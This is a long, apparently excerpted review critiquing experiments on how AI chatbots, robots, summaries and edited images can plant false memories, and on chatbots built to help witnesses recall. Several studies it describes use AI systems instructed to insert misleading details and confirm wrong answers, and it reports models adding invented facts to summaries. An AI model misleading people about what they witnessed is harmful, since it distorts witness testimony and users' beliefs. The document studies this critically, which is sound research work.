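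The control group is less useful for measuring the effect of the misleading questions. Its members answered none of the 25 questions before the memory test, and they probably took the test sooner after the video than the other participants did, because the interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes. A group that answered the same questions without the false details ("Was there a security camera in front of the store?") would have shown how much of the survey's effect came from those details.

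The study also had no human interviewer. Loftus and colleagues write in their history that the chatbots produced more false memories than "a more conventional way" of interviewing, which was an online form. A police officer who told witnesses that their wrong answers fitted the evidence might have misled them as much or more, but the study did not test this. A later experiment with 78 children, *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, included human interviewers, but it tested how well ChatGPT questioned the children without instructions to mislead them.

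### What counted as a false memory

Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone rated a planted detail above 4 on the seven-point scale, so a hesitant 5 counted as much as a certain 7. The test had no free recall and no questions about where a detail came from, and nobody warned participants beforehand that the interviewer might have been wrong. The test therefore can't distinguish a person who pictures a tattoo on the robber's arm from one who reasons that there must have been one because the police have it on record.

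Participants took the test without the chatbot in front of them and gave similar answers a week later, so politeness towards the chatbot is unlikely to explain all the errors. It is harder to rule out that they answered from belief rather than memory, even though they were asked "Did you see...?" A participant who trusted the chatbot had good reason to think the robbers came by car, and nothing in the following week would have changed their mind.

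Another difficulty is that "yes" was the wrong answer to all five questions about planted details. If praise from the chatbot made people readier to say yes in general, their false-memory scores would rise even if they remembered the car and the knife no differently. The test also included other things that people could wrongly claim to have seen, and a general tendency to say yes should raise errors there too. The paper doesn't report those errors by group, but the team has published its raw data, so readers could check.

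The test may also have missed some false memories because it covered only the five details the researchers had planted. GPT-4 often added other details, which varied between conversations, such as the suggestion that a camera had filmed the robbers' vehicle.

The confidence results are the hardest to interpret. The paper reports that people who talked to the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, with averages of 1.02 and 0.475. The researchers subtracted 4 from the rating of each false memory, so a 5 became 1 and a 7 became 3. A false memory therefore can't score less than 1, but three of the four groups averaged less than 1, so the averages appear to include zeros for people who had no false memories.

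If so, the score partly measures how many people made errors. For example, if three people in one group of ten and six in another have a false memory, and all of them rate it 6 (a score of 2), the groups average 0.6 and 1.2. The second group looks twice as confident, although everyone with a false memory is equally confident in it. The same problem affects the finding that confidence in false memories was still higher than in the control group after a week. Confidence in true memories, where this problem is much smaller, did not differ significantly between the groups in either test.

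### A share of answers, not of people

The 36.4% figure is the average number of planted details accepted (1.82) divided by five. The paper's abstract correctly calls it a share of responses, as does the project page at the MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked. But the paper's results section says that 36.4% of *users* were misled, and so does *AI and False Memories (Bachelor’s Thesis)*, a web page by one of the study's lead authors.

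The paper doesn't give the share of people who accepted at least one planted detail. With 91 errors and a maximum of five per person, at least 19 of the 50 people must have accepted one, and all of them could have. Flam changed the figure again in *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, writing for Bloomberg that about a third of the participants who were asked misleading questions later recalled the robbers arriving by car. The paper reports no separate result for the car. That detail may have been much easier or much harder to plant than the tattoo, and with only five planted details, one or two could account for a large part of the effect.

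### Who was more susceptible

Before collecting data, the team predicted that age, gender and education would affect how much the chatbots misled people. None was significantly linked to the number of false memories. This is only weak evidence that age doesn't matter, because Loftus and colleagues describe several earlier studies in which older adults accepted more misinformation than young ones.

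The same analysis covered about a dozen other characteristics, three of which were linked to false memories. People had more false memories if they had less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, or more interest in crime investigations. Chan and colleagues suggest that people who know AI but not chatbots may be unaware that chatbots make things up, and that people interested in crime investigations may have thought harder about the false details.

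These links are probably best treated as leads for later research. The analysis tested 17 effects, so about one would probably be significant by chance, and the link with interest in crime is the weakest of the three. The opposite results for AI and chatbots are also odd, because people who use one tend to use the other. When two characteristics overlap this much, a statistical model has to separate them using the few people who are high on one and low on the other, so the estimates can point in opposite directions by chance.

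The published analysis also doesn't include participants' group as a variable. It may show who made more errors after watching the video, but it can't show who was especially vulnerable to a chatbot. That would require evidence that a characteristic made more difference in the chatbot groups than in the control group. Participants' ratings of the AI's trustworthiness had no significant link with their false memories. This is surprising because trust in the source matters so much in experiments with human partners, but the sample may have been too small to detect a link.

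### Replications and follow-up studies

No other team appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the experiment. The MIT group later studied altered images and a chatbot that inserted errors into discussions of an article. Independent researchers have tested related questions. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports an experiment from Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which the false details came from AI summaries of a video, not from an interviewer.

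The closest follow-up is *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 people watched a 36-second video of a robbery and then wrote a witness statement with help from a GPT chatbot. Half used an unmodified chatbot, and half used one that followed a standard procedure for interviewing eyewitnesses. Neither version had instructions to mislead, which makes the experiment more realistic than the MIT study. But everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have remembered the robbery better without one. With 14 people in each group, it could also detect only a very large difference between the two versions.

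## Experiments with wrong details from AI summaries, conversations, robots and images

The robbery-video experiment couldn't show whether its generative chatbot misled people through conversation or simply by giving them more false text to read. In other experiments, people got false details from a robot, a chatbot discussion of an article, a summary of an accident they had watched, or an altered picture. Only one of these experiments gave people false information both in conversation and in plain writing, but the rest show how much false details can affect memory without any conversation.

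### A robot in the confederate's place

Huang, Cheng and Rajaram used the design in which a confederate misleads a participant, but replaced the confederate with a social robot, a machine built to interact with people. Their paper, *Unavoidable social contagion of false memory from robots to humans* (2024), reports two experiments with 120 participants in total. The robot occasionally gave participants wrong information before a recognition test, which asked whether they had encountered each item earlier. Participants then falsely recognised items that only the robot had mentioned.

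A robot makes a convenient confederate because it can deliver a line exactly the same way to every participant, whereas an actor may hesitate or look away before saying something false. But the researchers chose what the robot got wrong, so the experiments measured only how people respond to a talking machine's mistakes, not how often a language model makes them. The test is also limited because an item the robot mentioned a little earlier will feel familiar, and people who answer from familiarity will say yes without picturing anything.

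In one version of the study, the robot told participants once, in advance, that it had reservations about what it was going to say. Huang, Cheng and Rajaram found that this did not reduce false memories. In another version, the robot gave frequent warnings about particular items, and people still falsely remembered the items it had warned them about. The frequent warnings did make people more cautious overall, but general caution can also lead people to reject things they really saw. Suppose a participant would normally accept 80 of 100 items that appeared and 40 of 100 that did not, and accepts 70 and 30 after the warnings. They make fewer false claims, but they also deny seeing ten more items that they did see, and they are no better at telling which items came from the robot.

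The robot's warnings seem to have worked less well than those in experiments with written accounts, where telling people just before the test that a specific detail was false almost eliminated the misinformation effect. This may be because the robot only expressed doubt, so the item could still have been correct, and because it did so when people first heard the item. By the time of the test, they may have remembered the item but forgotten the doubt.

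Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes, similar to the single warning that failed. Huang, Cheng and Rajaram recommend that conversational agents avoid giving uncertain information or, failing that, warn people often. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second, since frequent warnings did not protect memory of the items they were about.

### Discussing an article with a misleading chatbot

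The MIT group behind the robbery-video experiment ran the study that comes closest to separating conversation from reading. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 participants read articles and then assigned them to one of five conditions:

- nothing further
- an honest AI summary of what they had read
- a misleading AI summary
- a discussion with an honest chatbot
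- a discussion with a misleading chatbot

If the groups were equal, each had 36 people. According to an online account of *Slip Through the Chat*, the topics were a shoplifting case in the UK, the effect of funding on drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the test had 15 questions, five of them about the false points, and that people could answer yes, no or unsure. Including "unsure" improves on a forced choice because people who have no idea don't have to guess.

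The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories, 2.92 times as many as reading only the original articles, according to the online account. This ratio is hard to judge without the underlying rates, since it could describe a rise from 5% to about 15% or from 20% to about 58%. It also compares the chatbot with no misinformation at all. Testing whether conversation adds to the effect requires comparing the chatbot with the misleading summary, and the MIT Media Lab describes the chatbot's rate of false recollection as significantly higher than the rate from misleading text.

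According to Hedrih, people who read the misleading summary did not reliably make more errors than the control group. This is surprising because false written accounts usually mislead people. The groups were small, so the result could be due to chance. The "unsure" option may have drawn people who would have followed the summary if forced to choose, or the false points may have been too easy to reject in a short text that contradicted what people had just seen. Whatever the reason, the summary's weak effect makes a chatbot look powerful by comparison, when its effect might be ordinary next to that of a typical misleading text.

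Pataranutaporn told Flam that people who received misleading summaries or chats also retained less of the real information from their reading, and were less confident about what they correctly recalled. Confidence was lowest after the misleading chatbot. By contrast, the generative chatbot in the robbery-video experiment seemed to raise confidence in false memories. It had confirmed people's wrong answers, whereas a chatbot that mixes errors into a discussion may leave people with a vague sense that they didn't read the article properly.

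These experiments tested memory for text, not for an event. The participants read a text and then read or discussed more text about the same subject, so the original and the false version had the same form. A witness who wonders whether a robber had a tattoo can check whether they can picture it, but an article about drug funding usually gives the reader nothing to picture. The reader can also go back and check the article. Participants had a sensible reason to accept some of what the chatbot said. Someone who has read one article on Thai politics may suppose that an AI knows more about the subject than the article covered, and may answer with what they now believe about Thailand instead of what they read. That is a serious failure of learning for anyone who studies with a chatbot, but it gives little guidance on whether a conversation can change what a witness remembers seeing.

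### Twenty summaries of a car accident

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first examined what mistakes AI systems make when they summarise a video, then tested how one kind of mistake affects people who have seen the video.

They used two 25-second animated clips made with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns right and hits a pedestrian, who falls, gets up and meets the driver. The only difference that matters is the sign at the junction, which is a stop sign in one clip and a yield sign in the other. The researchers gave each clip five times to both ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and asked for a factual and neutral summary of at least 300 words without speculation or invented facts. They then checked the 20 summaries against a list of 19 central details they had drawn up beforehand.

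| What the researchers found | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors in each summary | 7 to 21 |
| Central details left out, on average | 51.6% |
| Summaries that never mentioned the collision | 19 of 20 |
| Summaries with a wrong statement about a central detail | 13 of 20 |
| Summaries with a wrong statement about a minor detail | 18 of 20 |
| Summaries that added something not in the video | 12 of 20 |

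The added details included extra pedestrians and vehicles, erratic driving, and intentions that nobody could have inferred from the clip. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) paraphrases one summary in which the pedestrian shifted position slightly but never entered the road.

These summaries are very poor, but the figures are weak evidence about AI summaries in general. Both clips show almost the same scene, and one prompt produced all 20 texts, so the sample is much less varied than its size suggests. The prompt may also have caused some of the problems. Three hundred words take about two minutes to read aloud, so a model that has to write that much about 25 seconds of simple action has a lot of room to pad. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, and developers have released much stronger systems than either of the two tested. The results show that a fluent, detailed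 account of an accident can omit the accident, and that a user who asks for only facts may still not get them.

### The wrong road sign

Sim and colleagues recruited US adults for the memory experiment through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants. *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* ("Faulty AI summaries can distort memories of events"; Khusainov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the method. Of the 360 people who began, 331 finished both parts, and the analysis covered the 328 who passed the attention checks. Participants watched one of the two clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and answered 12 two-choice questions about the clip, such as whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

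The researchers themselves put the crucial error into the summaries. They took one of the better ChatGPT texts, removed sentences about details that differed between the clips, and inserted AI-generated sentences from other outputs, so that some people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign and vice versa. This allowed a fair comparison, because the two texts differed only in the sign, but it did not test the errors ChatGPT made on its own. The most common of these was omission, and no participant read a summary that left out the collision, so the study could not show whether such a summary would make people forget it. Readers who had watched a car knock someone down might well notice the omission and distrust the rest of the summary.

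Of the people whose summary mentioned the correct sign, 83.6% chose the right answer, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary mentioned the wrong one. This gap of 39 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. A false sign in an AI summary seems to have roughly the same effect as one in a questionnaire, which produced a 34-point gap in a 1978 study by Loftus, Miller and Burns. The delays and materials differed between the studies, so the extra five points are not strong evidence of a larger effect.

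SmarterArticles notes that 44.8% is worse than a coin toss. But with about 164 people in the misled half of the sample, the margin of error is nearly eight points either way, so the result is also compatible with 50%, though the gap between the two groups is a secure finding.

### What a group without a summary would show

Press coverage has described the result as a halving of recall accuracy, but the 83.6% used as the baseline came from people who had just read the correct answer in an accurate summary. Measuring how much the misleading summary reduced accuracy would require a comparison group that read no summary, and the experiment does not appear to have included one. Sim and colleagues, and Khusainov in a longer account, describe only participants who read either a misleading or an accurate summary.

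A simple calculation reproduces both scores without assuming that any memory was altered. Suppose 1,000 people watched the clip a day or two ago and only 284 of them remember the sign. Those 284 answer correctly whichever sign the summary mentions. The other 716 never noticed the sign or have forgotten it, and 77% of them, about 552, choose the one they have just read about. The remaining 164 choose the other.

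When the summary is accurate, the 284 people who remember and the 552 who follow the summary all answer correctly (836 out of 1,000). When it is misleading, the 552 answer incorrectly, and only the 284 who remember and the 164 who go against the summary answer correctly (448 out of 1,000). These totals match the published scores of 83.6% and 44.8%.

The two numbers in the example can be calculated from the results. Let *r* be the share of people who remember the sign and *f* the share of the others who follow the summary. The accurate group scores *r* + (1 − *r*)*f* and the misled group scores *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*). These scores add up to 1 + *r*, so *r* is 0.836 + 0.448 − 1, or 0.284. Substituting this into the first expression gives an *f* of about 0.77.

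Under the same assumptions, about 64% of people who read no summary should choose the right sign. The 284 would still be right, and half of the other 716 would guess correctly, for a total of 642 out of 1,000.

Suppose instead that the misleading summary does overwrite memories. In an extreme version, 672 of the 1,000 people remember the sign, and the other 328 ignore the summary and guess, with 164 guessing correctly. An accurate summary changes no answers, so 836 people are again right. A misleading summary replaces the memory of 388 of the 672, and all 388 choose the wrong sign. That leaves 284 who remember and 164 who guess correctly, or 448 in total. These scores match the published ones, as before, but this time people who read no summary should be right 84% of the time.

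| | Accurate summary | Misleading summary | No summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory overwritten | 83.6% | 44.8% | about 64% |
| Many memories overwritten | 83.6% | 44.8% | about 84% |
| What the experiment measured | 83.6% | 44.8% | no such group reported |

A third group would therefore make it much clearer what happened. A score near 64% would mean that gap-filling alone could explain the results, and that the accurate summary helped people about as much as the misleading one hurt them. A score near 84% would mean that the misleading summary had led many people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have answered correctly.

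Even that would not prove that it erased any memories, because some of those people might still remember a stop sign but trust the written account more than their own memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test would help to distinguish memory loss from trust in the account.

The largest of the 1978 experiments gives one hint about the missing score. Students in it who had read nothing about the sign were guessing by the second day, and Sim and colleagues also tested their participants on the second day. If people who watched the animated clip forgot the sign as quickly, a group without a summary would score about 50%. The accurate summary would then have raised scores by some 34 points, and the misleading one would have lowered them by only about five. But a film may hold attention better than slides, and people online may watch differently from students in a room, so the extra group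 would still have to be run to find out.

The other eleven questions don't show whether participants had noticed the sign either. Participants answered 91.4% of them correctly on average, and 96.6% knew that the accident had happened in daylight, which the summary did not mention. But someone can remember a sunny street and a car hitting a pedestrian without ever having looked at the sign. The results therefore don't establish SmarterArticles' claim that people kept the video in mind and swapped one piece of it for the version they read, because anyone who hadn't noticed the sign had no memory of it to replace.

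### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional transcriber had, but everyone read a text that began as ChatGPT output. Among people who read the misleading version, 46.3% of those who thought an AI had written it chose the right sign, compared with 43.4% of those who thought a person had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither people's trust in AI nor their use of chatbots was significantly linked to how far the summary misled them.

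The experiment was too small to support Neuroscience News's conclusion that knowing an AI wrote the text "offered zero cognitive defense". If the four groups were about equal, each had about 82 people, and the margin of error on the difference between the two labels is about 15 percentage points. The AI label could have helped 18 people in a hundred or harmed 12. A large protective effect seems unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

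The label told readers that an AI wrote the text, but not that the text might be wrong, so the result doesn't show that a warning failed. Many people think of AI as accurate, so the label may have reassured some readers while it alerted others. The comparison text was also attributed to a professional. The result suggests that these participants trusted an AI about as much as a paid transcriber, which agrees with the household-scene experiments by Allan and colleagues.

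More demanding safeguards may work better. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in the report distorted people's memory of the incident. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, the same team reports that two safeguards, including having people actively review the text, gave partial protection. As in *Slip Through the Chat*, participants read about the incident rather than witnessing it.

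An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), compared three remedies: a plain disclaimer that AI text may mislead, a fuller advance message meant to lower people's trust in AI-generated information, and a correction of the false content afterwards. The study measured people's reasoning rather than their memory.

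### Edited photographs and generated video

A written summary asks the reader to imagine the wrong sign. A doctored picture shows it to them, which ought to make the error harder to tell from the original. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), another study from MIT, tested this with 200 people in four groups of 50. Everybody looked at a set of 24 images, some of the kind that news websites use and others personal, such as wedding photographs. After an unrelated task lasting a few minutes, they saw the set again in one of four forms:

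| | Still pictures | Short AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | The same images again | Videos made from the originals |
| AI-edited images | Edited images | Videos made from the edited images |

This arrangement lets researchers study editing and animation separately. Both can introduce errors. An edit might add soldiers to a photograph of a peaceful protest, an example from an earlier version of *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024). Animation is less obviously risky, but a model that turns a photograph into a video has to generate what happens next, so it can add events that nobody photographed, even when the original picture is unedited.

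Edited images led to significantly more false recollections than unedited ones. Videos made from edited images had the strongest effect, with 2.05 times as many false recollections as in the control group, which saw the original images twice. Confidence in false memories was also highest among people who saw these videos, but it was only 1.19 times the control group's level.

Errors in this task may have little to do with vividness. People saw two versions of the same photograph a few minutes apart. Unless they spotted the change, they had good reason to think the second was the first shown again, and seeing a picture again normally improves memory of it. Someone who then reports soldiers at the protest is describing a picture they did see, and is wrong only about which viewing it came from. That is still a source-monitoring error, and it could also happen to someone who sees a news photograph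 and later an altered copy on social media. But it differs from being led to remember soldiers at a protest that one attended.

The study also had no group that only read about the changes, so we can't tell how much the images contributed to the errors. A caption reading "soldiers stood behind the crowd" might have caused just as many.

A team at University College Cork showed nearly 440 people deepfaked film clips, in which AI had put one person's face on another's body. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that the clips altered how around half of the participants remembered the film.

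That doesn't make synthetic video a uniquely dangerous way to distort memory. More than half of the people who read the misleading accident summary chose the wrong sign, although the tests differ too much for a close comparison. Video might still distort visual memories, such as who stood where in a crowd, more than text does. Testing this would require running the MIT design with a fifth group that reads the false details.

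### Does conversation add anything to reading?

*Slip Through the Chat* is the only one of these experiments to put the question directly, and its answer is yes.

The experiment doesn't show why, though. A discussion usually takes longer than reading a summary and gives a chatbot several chances to mention the same false point. People who chat also write replies, so they may type the error themselves. A longer summary that stated the false point three times and asked readers to restate it might have made the difference much smaller. The robbery-video experiment has the same weakness.

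Comparing results across the studies is little help in judging whether chatting with an AI distorts memory more than reading does. Reading a false sentence produced a gap of 39 points in the road-sign experiment but had no reliable effect in *Slip Through the Chat*. Both studies used AI-written summaries but differed in almost everything else, including what people had first seen, how long they waited, how many answers they could choose from and whether the comparison group had read the correct detail. Because reading alone can produce such different results, a strong effect from a chatbot in one study and a weak effect from a text in another is no evidence that the chat made the difference. The robot experiments don't settle the question either, because they did not compare the robot's spoken errors with the same errors in writing.

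Conversation may also protect people's memories in some cases, because someone talking to a chatbot can object to a wrong detail, such as a tattoo they didn't see, while a reader can't question a summary. In the video-call experiment by Kękuś and colleagues, people who questioned a partner's wrong detail usually got that item right later. A chatbot that accepts the objection may distort memory less than a written error would, but one that responds by citing records it doesn't have may distort it more.

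A fairer test would expose people to the same false details, in the same words and the same number of times, whether they chatted or only read. Everyone would watch the same event. One group would then talk to a misleading chatbot, and each person in a second group would read the transcript of one of those conversations. A third group would read a short summary that stated each error once, and a fourth would read nothing. If the people who chatted made more errors than those who read the transcripts, taking part in the conversation would have increased the errors. If those two groups made equally many errors, and both made more than the summary readers, repetition and confirmation would be the likelier cause, and a written document that repeated and confirmed its own errors would be just as much of a risk.

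## Experiments in which AI helps people remember

A chatbot can also ask witnesses what they saw without suggesting answers. Asking soon after the event may even help their memory, because people who recall something early tend to recall more of it later. Researchers have tested chatbots designed to interview witnesses this way, and have also studied people writing witness statements with an ordinary GPT model.

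### An initial account typed to a chatbot

Police guidance in England and Wales sets out how to take an initial account, a short report from a witness soon after an event and before the full interview. Officers can't always take one, for example when a large crowd has seen the incident. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested whether a scripted chatbot could take the account instead.

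Ninety adults watched a one-minute video in which two people rob a corner shop and run off, and the shopkeeper chases them. Within ten minutes, 30 typed an initial account to the chatbot, ChatCharlie, 30 gave one to a human interviewer, and 30 gave none. A week later, Adam interviewed all of them, first asking for an account in their own words and then asking specific questions.

*Chatbots and the Initial Account Interview for Gathering Eyewitness Information* (Adam, 2025) includes ChatCharlie's full script. The chatbot tells witnesses not to guess and to say when they don't know an answer, then asks for everything they remember. Next it asks how many people they saw and asks the same questions about each, such as what they wore on their feet and whether they had anything with them. At the end, it asks whether the witness wants to change anything. The script contains no weapon, colour or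 action from the robbery. The chatbot never comments on whether an answer is right, although one message thanks the witness and calls the account "really helpful".

The researchers scored the later interviews against a list of 111 details. They counted wrong descriptions of things in the video as errors, such as calling a brown jacket black, and things that did not appear in the video as confabulations.

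| Initial account | Correct details | Errors | Confabulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To ChatCharlie | 56.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 | 88.9% |
| To a person | 52.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 89.9% |
| None | 38.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 85.2% |

People who had used ChatCharlie gave almost 50% more correct details than people who had given no initial account. Their accuracy was only about four percentage points higher, so an early account mainly helped people remember more. The chatbot and the human interviewer did not differ significantly in correct details or accuracy, but groups of 30 are too small to show that they work equally well. On the specific questions, the ChatCharlie group made more errors than the in-person group (4.1 versus 2.3) and about as many as the group with no initial account.

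The paper's text and table disagree about confabulations. According to the text, both groups that gave an initial account confabulated less than the group that didn't, but the table shows the lowest figure for the group that didn't. The table is probably right, because Adam's thesis gives separate figures for the two stages of the interview, and they add up to the table's totals. The averages and spreads in the table also closely reproduce the published p-values, provided that the in-person group is the one that differs from the other two. So talking to a person early on seems to have led to slightly more confabulation a week later, while typing to ChatCharlie made no clear difference. Adam suggests that people who have built rapport with an interviewer may fill gaps in their memory to be helpful.

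Here too, confidence did not predict accuracy, either straight after the initial account or a week later. Straight after the account, people who had talked to a person were more confident than ChatCharlie users that they had remembered a lot correctly (3.5 and 2.8 out of 5). A week later their confidence had dropped to 1.2, the lowest of the three groups, although they remembered far more than the people who had given no initial account.

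The group that gave no initial account did no other task instead. The experiment therefore shows that an early account is better than none, but it can't show what the chatbot contributed, since the same questions on paper might have worked as well.

### The same idea on paper, and a chatbot that follows up

Psychologists had already produced a paper version, the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet for witnesses whom police can't interview soon after a crime. Gabbert, whose earlier experiment had pairs of witnesses unknowingly mislead each other, developed it with colleagues. According to *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, the booklet asks people to picture the scene again, think back to how they felt, and write down everything they remember, however trivial. These techniques come from the cognitive interview, a questioning method that helps cooperative witnesses recall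 more. The booklet asks for a full statement, unlike an initial account, which is brief and helps police decide what to do immediately.

In several studies, people who filled in the booklet straight after watching a mock crime gave more correct details than people who simply wrote down what they remembered. In a 2009 experiment, people who had used the booklet also recalled more correct details later than a control group did. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw cite that result in *Protecting victim and witness statement* (2021) as a reason to build a chatbot around the cognitive interview.

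Researchers showed 127 adults a video of a man harassing a colleague at work, then had them record what happened with one of four tools, all of which looked like a text chat on a phone. One tool was a chatbot that picked out key words from each answer and used them in its next question. If a witness mentioned someone named Mike, the chatbot asked for more about Mike.

| Tool | Correct details | Extra descriptive details | Wrong details |
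|---|---|---|---|
| One open question | 14.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Open question and a list of fixed follow-ups | 16.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot asking the fixed follow-ups one by one | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Chatbot asking about the witness's own words | 17.9 | 4.1 | 1.5 |

The second and third tools asked the same questions and got similar results, so presenting the questions as a conversation seems to have added little. The tool that followed up on people's own words drew significantly more descriptive details than any other, but it drew significantly more correct details overall only when compared with the single open question. The list of fixed follow-ups drew about twice as many wrong details as the open question, perhaps because people guessed when asked about things they hadn't noticed.

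Participants took no later memory test, so these results cover only what people report straight after an event. A company with a commercial interest in the chatbot paid for the study, and one of the three researchers had co-created the company's product.

A chatbot that repeats only the witness's words can't introduce a false detail, but it can ask follow-up questions about one the witness has already given. A witness who mistakenly types that the man locked the door may then have to describe how he locked it. The experiments in which people had to answer questions about things that never happened suggest this is risky, especially if the interviewer then confirms the answer.

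### Why early recall helps, and how it can backfire

New memories are fragile and become more stable over time. Recalling an event early on seems to strengthen the memory. Psychologists use this effect in retrieval practice, which means bringing something to mind instead of seeing or reading it again. A written account also preserves what the witness said before anyone else could influence them.

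Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a witnessed event increases eyewitness suggestibility*, found that recalling an event made people more susceptible to later misinformation about it, even though recall should strengthen a memory and help it resist misinformation. (This is Jason Chan, not the Samantha Chan who led the robbery-video experiment.) They showed 36 students a 40-minute episode of the television thriller *24*. Half of the students then answered questions about 24 details, such as what a terrorist used to knock out a flight attendant, while the others played Tetris. After other tasks lasting about 25 minutes, everyone listened to a recap of the episode. It gave eight of the details correctly, left out eight and changed eight, so that some students heard about a chloroform rag instead of a hypodermic syringe.

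On the final test, students who had answered the early questions reported the false details about 20 percentage points more often than those who had played Tetris. The difference was about the same among 60 older adults with an average age of about 73. Psychologists now call this effect retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, meaning that recalling an event makes people more likely to adopt misinformation they encounter afterwards.

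In a third experiment, designed to find the cause, 48 students had to report every answer they could remember, whether it came from the episode or the recap. Those who had taken the early test recalled 21 percentage points more of the false details, so they had learned the recap's errors better. They recalled 13 points more of the details the recap left out, but this advantage almost disappeared for the details it changed, where they recalled the original version 54% of the time, compared with 52% for the other group. Chan, Thomas and Bulevich concluded that recalling a detail may also leave it open to interference for a while.

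Later research favours the explanation based on learning. In *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (Thomas, Gordon and colleagues, 2017), people who had taken an early test spent longer reading the sentences that contained false details. When they had to do a second task while reading, the early test no longer made them more suggestible. People apparently learn from the question about the syringe that the weapon matters, so they pay attention when the recap mentions a chloroform rag.

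Thomas and colleagues compared an early test with a more direct way of drawing attention to details: underlining them in sentences printed in red. In an immediate final test, people gave the false answer to 34% of the misleading items after an early test and 33% after reading the red text, compared with 23% when they had neither. In a second experiment, another 132 students took the final test 48 hours later. The early test no longer increased errors, and people who had taken it were right more often overall than those who had not (60% compared with 46%), a benefit not seen with the red text.

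The harm does not always fade. In *Paradoxical Effects of Testing* (2011), a study by Jason Chan and a colleague, people who had taken an early test were still more likely to report false details a week later than those who had not. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the harm lasted in this study because people listened to a recording of the recap and could not slow down to think about a detail. Warnings are a more practical remedy. In another experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, telling people about errors in the recap and asking them to separate it from the episode removed the extra suggestibility. People who had taken the early test then remembered the episode better than those who had not.

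Real witnesses face much longer delays. According to *Telling a good story*, cases in New York City took an average of more than 600 days to reach a jury in 2016, and witnesses may describe the event repeatedly and hear other versions of it in that time. None of these experiments shows how early recall and misinformation interact over such a long period.

The ChatCharlie experiment doesn't settle this either, because the researchers planted no false details during the week between the two interviews. Giving an early account may be less risky than taking the tests in the *24* experiments, since most of those test questions were about the same details that the recap later mentioned. Researchers could test this directly by giving some ChatCharlie users a misleading summary after their initial account and comparing them with people who read the same summary without first giving an account.

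### Writing a statement with GPT

Unlike ChatCharlie, an ordinary chatbot can offer to write the statement. Zhou and colleagues had their 28 participants wait 15 minutes after the silent robbery video, then use GPT-4 in whatever way they found helpful to produce a detailed statement. Thirteen used the default version, and the other 15 used a guided version instructed to ask follow-up questions based on what the person had already said. If someone mentioned a vehicle, the guided chatbot could ask its colour but not whether it was red.

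An hour later, both groups averaged 24.2 out of 50 on questions about the video. The equal scores don't establish that the two versions were equally safe. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and if only "yes" and "no" earned points, someone who had never seen the video would average 25 by guessing "yes" or "no" at random. Participants may still have remembered something, since those who answered "unsure" gave up the chance of a lucky guess, but a score this close to chance is hard to interpret. Nobody took a memory test before using GPT, so the study also can't show how accuracy changed.

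The clearest difference was in opinions of the intruder, whom people who had used the default version rated less favourably (8.2 on average) than the guided group did (10.0). An experiment on physical touch, described earlier, likewise found that an accusation changed judgements more than memories. But the difference in ratings of the intruder had a p-value of 0.043, and it would not remain significant after a strict adjustment for the four kinds of opinion that Zhou and colleagues compared.

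Participants also reported how clearly they felt they understood the incident. In the guided group, people who felt they understood it clearly tended to score higher on the memory test (a correlation of 0.55, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). In the default group, people who felt this way tended instead to rate GPT's output as more accurate (0.66). Zhou and colleagues suggest that guidance kept people's sense of clarity closer to what they actually remembered. But with so few participants, the true correlation in the guided group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the paper reports no direct test of whether the groups differed.

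The interviews afterwards are more informative because they show how people divided the work with GPT. Some submitted a statement that GPT had written entirely. Others edited its text, copied parts of it, or wrote everything themselves and had it tidy up the language. One participant, who described using GPT as a "recall coach", asked only for advice on how to remember an event. GPT listed things to think about, such as the setting and the time, and the participant then wrote the statement alone. This use carries little risk of picking up a false detail, because the advice would suit almost any event.

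Other people took the less safe approach of asking the default version what they might have missed. One received the question, "Was there an accomplice acting as a lookout for the intruder?" The participant found such questions useful for noticing aspects of the event they had neglected. But GPT had not seen the video, and the participant's description of their first account doesn't mention a lookout. The question was probably based on what robberies are usually like, so it suggested a lookout as well as prompting the participant to remember more.

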